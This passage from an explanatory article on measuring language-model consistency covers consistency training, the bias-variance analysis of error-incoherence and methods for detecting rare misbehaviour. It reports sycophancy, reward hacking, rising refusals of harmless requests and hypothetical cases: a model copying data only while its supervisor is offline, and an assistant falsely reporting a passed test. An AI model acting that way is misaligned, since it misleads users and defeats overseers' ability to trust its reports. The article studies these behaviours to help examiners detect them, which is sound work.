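| | Untrained | Control | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical profit from a statement and its negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
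| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Training on facts alone had made the model slightly less coherent on both measures. The truth penalty alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not improve the results for the two formats, so that improvement came from the bettor. Eight of the ten models met the standard for stable results that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. One of four 7-billion-parameter models trained with the same settings collapsed, but none did in a small follow-up with different settings.

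### Empty answers and vague rules

Models can also collapse when developers train them to match their descriptions of themselves. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B stated a rule for a category of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately responded to a request of that kind. The training rewarded pairs in which the response followed the rule. The researchers could adjust the rules to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rules, or both.

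Without safeguards, models tended to state the rule "be safe" for everything, which is too vague to predict any response. A model could also get a perfect score by refusing every request and stating that as its rule. As safeguards, Pres and colleagues had several model judges with different ethical outlooks score each pair, since a vague rule makes the judges disagree. They also penalised refusals that the rule didn't require.

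Another model used Llama's stated rules to write requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36 percent of such requests before the rules were trained and 92 percent afterwards. Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from about 1 to 10 percent. A model's behaviour can therefore fit a stated rule better while the model becomes less useful.

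### Spreading one error

Suppose a model compares the heights of ten people and gets 44 of the 45 pairs right, but believes the shortest person is taller than the tallest. To become consistent while keeping that belief, it has to change at least eight right answers. It believes each of the other eight people is shorter than the tallest person and taller than the shortest, and for each of them, those two beliefs together contradict the mistaken one. After the changes, the model would be consistent but have at least nine comparisons wrong.

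Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, studied this kind of spread in small models trained from scratch on texts by 15 simulated authors. The texts described the order of 200 objects in an artificial language. Each author was consistent but disagreed with the others. Some of the models broke a rule about chains of comparisons in more than 15 percent of tests. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* attributes such conflicts to the way the models combine their sources, which amounts to a vote on each sentence.

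Betz and Richardson then had each model write a text that drew out some consequences of statements it strongly believed, and trained the model on that text. Over the course of 300 rounds, the model's credences became more coherent on most measures.

In the last stage, the researchers taught each model a statement that contradicted something all of its authors had agreed on. While self-training continued, the models came to believe the statement and adjusted related credences roughly as Bayes' rule requires, without becoming noticeably less coherent. When the researchers replaced the self-written texts with a record of the model's old beliefs, its credences moved to around 0.5 and violations in chains of comparisons more than quadrupled.

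Self-training spread the new statement through the model's other beliefs even though it was false by the standard of the original texts. Betz and Richardson present this as rational learning, which it would be if the statement were true. Their models were tiny and were trained on only one subject, so it is uncertain how far a false claim would spread in a large model.

### Training that entrenches sycophancy

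Consistency training can also strengthen a fault the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first taught open-weight models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In the sycophancy test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, and ask whether that's right. Sycophancy decreased in only 25 percent of 174 experiments.

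One method trains a model to respond to a question that includes the user's opinion as it would respond to the question alone. This should reduce sycophancy in an ordinary model. But Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic responses even to the question alone, so the method trained them to repeat those responses when the opinion was included. The rate of sycophantic answers rose by an average of 10.0 percentage points with this method, and by 18.8 with a variant that matches the model's activations instead of its text.

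The same two methods reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to score well, by 48.5 and 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training favours whichever behaviour is more uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely.

The danger seems smaller for finished chatbots. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction training, but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. A less expected side effect appeared on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, where scores rose in 489 of 494 cases, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for faults again afterwards, at the model size the developer plans to release.

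### What to measure again

After any repair, an examiner should repeat the original consistency test with questions that the repair didn't use. That test can't detect most of the failures above, so the examiner also needs to measure other properties.

| Measure | Unseen questions to use | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | New wordings and formats, several runs of each | Answers stay the same only in the trained format |
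| Logical consistency and coherence | New topics and logical relations, each question in a fresh session | Only the trained relation improves |
| Accuracy | Facts with known answers, including some that follow from others | Answers that were right before the repair are now wrong |
| Informativeness | Easy facts, hard facts and invented places or people | Credences are all near 0.5, or equally extreme for every kind of question |
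| Response to users | The same question with a right hint, a wrong hint and no hint | The model agrees with wrong hints more often |
| Refusals | Harmless and harmful requests close to the boundary | The model refuses more harmless requests |

The invented names test whether a model's confidence depends on what it knows. Dragonevskiy found that before he did any training, Qwen2.5 7B was close to coherent on most of his questions but nearly certain of almost every answer. SmolLM3, a smaller model from another developer, was more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should be.

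Testing a model on new wordings shows whether it learned the relation between a statement and its negation or only a phrase. Dragonevskiy trained Microsoft's Phi-3.5 with negations that used the Russian for "it is not the case that", and tested it with "it is false that". With the new wording, the typical profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control model. With the trained wording it was practically zero, so most but not all of the improvement carried over.

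Consistency should also be tested in different settings. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced contradictions in deductive questions but increased them in questions about the best explanation for something. Testing only deduction would have shown an improvement and missed the increase.

When a repair involves training, the examiner should compare the repaired model with both the original and a control that had the same training without the consistency part. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, the control was less coherent than the original, so comparing the repaired model only with the control would have overstated the benefit. The examiner should also test each trained model separately. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, the four models averaged 70 percent on chains of comparisons, but one scored 97.5 percent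 and two did no better than guessing.

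## What each failure says about a model's aims and reliability

If a coding assistant deletes a user's files in every run, it may be following a bad rule or pursuing an aim its developers didn't intend. An accident seems more likely if it deletes them in only one run out of a hundred. Alexander Hägele and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

### Bias and variance

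Hägele and colleagues run a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average across separate runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

The simplest case is a software test that the model's code either passes (1) or fails (0). If the code passes in a share $p$ of runs, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.7$, the error of 0.3 consists of 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so error-incoherence is 0.21/0.3, or 70 percent. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, but it is undefined if the model never fails.

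When a question has more than two options, error-incoherence also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model chooses the right option in 40 percent of runs. If it chooses the same wrong option in all the other runs, its error-incoherence, measured by squared error, is 40 percent, compared with 60 percent if it spreads those runs evenly over three wrong options.

In 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. In most experiments they ran each question at least 30 times. Variance across runs made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning.

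Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half. Error-incoherence was higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. This comparison controls for difficulty, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning makes a model erratic. Some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible.

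The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the results were noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced their bias faster than their variance.

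Hägele and colleagues link bias to a wrong aim because a capable model that steadily pursues a wrong aim should reach much the same bad outcome every time. They compare inconsistent failures to industrial accidents, and in their blog post they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. If inconsistent failures are more likely, they argue, developers should worry relatively more about setting the wrong goals in training and less about an AI that coherently pursues a goal nobody trained it for.

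### A larger share of a smaller error

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.05, and its successor has 0.01 and 0.04. The total error drops from 0.25 to 0.05, but variance's share of it rises from 20 to 80 percent.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, imagines a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias, and asks why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone that it won't pursue harmful goals. One of the paper's researchers replied that such a model would still be safer, because any goal it wrongly pursued would be less likely to stay the same across runs and over time. Another agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated what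 the results imply for AI safety. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", though the abstract on the ICLR conference site still uses "incoherence".

They also disagreed about model size. RobertM wrote that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The first researcher answered that two of the three main settings showed the opposite. One of those was the mathematical exercise, and the other was a survey Sohl-Dickstein (2023) ran for an earlier blog post, in which people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence and coherence. Neither measures the errors of a working chatbot, so the link between reasoning length and variance is much better supported than any claim about size.

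### Steady errors and steady aims

Even a large bias may not come from an aim. A vote across 50 runs can produce a wrong answer to a science question just because one wrong option looks plausible. RobertM notes that the small models in the mathematical exercise missed their target because they weren't able to reach it.

An examiner can change the circumstances to find out whether a steady error comes from an aim. Suppose a travel assistant always books expensive hotels from the same chain, even though users ask for cheap ones.

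| Possible explanation | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| It sees only the first page of search results | Show it every hotel | It books a cheap one |
| It thinks the user's employer is paying | Tell it who is paying | It books a cheap one |
| It picks whatever is at the top of the list | Reorder the list | It books a different hotel |
| It favours the chain | Make all three changes, then close the chain's usual booking page | It looks for another way to book the same chain |

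The last result would be the best evidence of an aim, because the assistant would be changing its method to reach the same outcome. (It still wouldn't show where the aim came from. A hidden instruction from the travel company would have the same effect.)

Varied behaviour can also serve a single aim. A salesperson on commission might recommend the same camera to two customers, praising its price to one and its lens to the other. An examiner would find a lot of variance in what the salesperson said, but none in which camera was recommended. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. This can show that the answers vary, but not whether they serve the same aim. Sometimes an aim even requires randomness. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as in rock paper scissors, where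 a predictable player loses.

Another forum post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests three possible causes of high variance: a model may lose track of an instruction from early in a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating the failed tasks with the instruction restated just before the decision, and then with a way for the model to request more information. Any failures that remained would point to a problem with the model's values. The post predicts that forgotten instructions are the most common cause, but reports no experiment.

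### Sycophancy

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same weak business plan. One says he wrote it, and the chatbot calls it promising because the market is growing. The other says a competitor wrote it, and the chatbot calls it weak because the costs are high. Both replies mention real features of the plan, neither contradicts itself, and repeating either conversation would produce the same verdict. Someone would notice the fault only by comparing the two replies.

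Combining all the runs can make sycophancy look like noise. If half the users are authors and half are competitors, the chatbot calls the plan promising half the time, and its error-incoherence is 50 percent, the same as if it had answered by coin toss. But within each group the variance is zero, and the user's opinion predicts every answer.

An examiner should therefore write several versions of the question with the same facts but different opinions attached, run each version several times, and compare the verdicts. A gentler tone towards the author isn't sycophancy if the verdict stays the same.

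In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions and told them to choose one from each pair and answer it. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker probably wouldn't like, which the paper calls covert sycophancy. The effect was 310 points on the chess rating scale, so a model would choose such a question over a similar one with a more welcome answer only about 14 percent of the time.

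The pattern is visible only across many choices, because any single one would look innocent. But ordinary users don't usually offer a chatbot a choice of questions, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would tell a user who asked only the uncomfortable one, or whether their answer would depend on who was asking.

### Do models have coherent preferences?

Choices that all fit one ranking can look like evidence that a model has values and will act on them, and Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew roughly this conclusion in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. The largest models made circular choices in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 percent for random choices. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when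 the researchers translated the questions, reworded them, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that GPT-4o favoured some of 11 countries over others when it had to choose, but not when it could answer "no preference". Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

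The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording of a forced choice, while Khan and colleagues changed which answers were available. Someone who doesn't care which mug they use but has to pick one might always take the blue one. Their choices would be stable and free of cycles, but that wouldn't show they would pay extra for blue.

The exchange rate between lives doesn't settle how much the model cares either. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value that a model seems to place on saving $N$ people from a country:

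$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by $g$, one life from the favoured country is worth $e^{g/a}$ lives from the other. With $g = 1.15$, that is about ten lives if $a = 0.5$ and about three if $a = 1$. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that the number of lives has little effect on its choices.

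A similar dispute concerns models that always choose option A. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it chose whichever came first. The model consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that a model that always picks A is indifferent between the options but has to choose one, and they average over both orders to remove the effect.

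Wang and colleagues instead count such choices as incoherent. They put the options in random order, so a model that always picks A is in effect choosing at random and often produces circles. In their experiment with questions, more capable models produced fewer circles, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the models with the strongest tendency to choose by position changed the correlation to −0.60. For a set of professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Newer models may therefore seem more coherent partly because they are less prone to choosing by position.

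Other work from 2026 also finds that models' choices are orderly but sensitive to irrelevant details. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models chose coherently with respect to economic content, but distinguishes this from ignoring economically irrelevant features. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. The models' judgments about what that person would prefer were persistently inconsistent, particularly across different types of question.

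Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether coherent preferences affect a model's work. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that had not been used to fit them. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that if its text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low.

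Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could vary the quality of their work, because they produced the better text 76.8 percent of the time when told how important it was to perform well. The promised outcome could also affect quality. When winning would fund something generally harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for no particular cause.

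The result shows that a clear ranking doesn't always motivate a model, but it doesn't show the ranking is meaningless. A conscientious translator might prefer one charity to another and still work equally hard for both. A better test for a worrying preference is a decision in which the model could act on it, such as how to divide a limited supply of medicine between two countries, with an equal split as one option.

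### Misbehaviour in one run out of a hundred

A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of its runs will look stable on most tests. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ runs is $0.99^n$. For a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, an examiner needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 runs. The number grows in proportion as the behaviour gets rarer.

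| Share of runs with misbehaviour | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 29,956 |

Thirty runs per question may be enough to estimate how a model's ordinary errors divide into bias and variance, but about three times in four they would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of runs. Even 300 runs without the behaviour are compatible with a rate of up to 1 percent, which could mean 10,000 incidents a day for a model that handles a million sessions a day.

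An examiner looking for rare misbehaviour should try many different prompts before repeating any of them. Suppose the model misbehaves every time, but only on 1 percent of prompts. Running one randomly chosen prompt 300 times would have a 1 percent chance of revealing this, while running 300 different prompts once each would have a 95 percent chance. The second method would work just as well if the misbehaviour were random. If misbehaviour appears, the examiner can run that prompt again many times. Misbehaviour that returns in nearly every run has a trigger in the prompt, while misbehaviour that rarely returns depends on chance or on something the examiner hasn't held fixed. The prompts should resemble those the model will receive in use, because the test can't detect a trigger that none of its prompts contain.

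Error-incoherence can also mislead most when misbehaviour is rare. If a model secretly copies private data in 1 percent of runs of the same task, its error is 0.01 and its squared bias is 0.0001, so variance makes up 99 percent of the error. This measure makes the failures look like accidents, even if the model does exactly the same thing each time it copies the data.

In the exchange about RobertM's criticisms, one of the researchers wrote that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true if the schemer acts at every opportunity and the examiner scores those opportunities separately. Suppose a model copies data only when its supervisor is offline, which happens by chance in 1 percent of runs. If the examiner scores all the runs together, they show almost pure variance. Separating them by whether the supervisor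 was online shows that the model misbehaves in every offline run and never in the others.

### Single transcripts and changed answers

One clean transcript is almost no evidence against rare misbehaviour, because a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs produces a clean one 99 percent of the time. One bad transcript is stronger evidence, since it shows that the model can behave that way in those circumstances, but it doesn't show how often. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations will produce about 100 examples in ten million, and people tend to share the most striking conversations. Anyone judging the model from such a transcript should rerun the prompt with the same settings and ask how many conversations someone searched to find it.

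A changed answer is weak evidence of a lie. Lying means asserting something you believe to be false, usually to deceive. If a model says on Monday that a drug is safe with alcohol and on Tuesday that it isn't, at least one answer is wrong. Larger gaps between related answers tend to mean larger errors. But the model may be uncertain and give each answer in some of its runs. A difference in the question, the assigned role or the user's apparent opinion could also explain the change. Some models bet against credences they have stated, but that doesn't prove they lied either, because a poor method of eliciting the credence can produce the same mismatch.

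To argue that a model is lying, an examiner would first need to know what it says when it has nothing to gain. Suppose a coding assistant has a log showing that its program failed a test. Asked neutrally whether the program passed, it says no in 99 of 100 runs. When the prompt adds that a failure will end the project, it says yes in 80 of 100 runs with the same log. Random variation can't explain that difference. The case for lying is stronger if the assistant keeps trying to fix the failure while it reports success, because it is then acting as if its neutral answer were true. If its neutral answers had been split 60 to 40, a single false report would have shown only that the assistant is unreliable.
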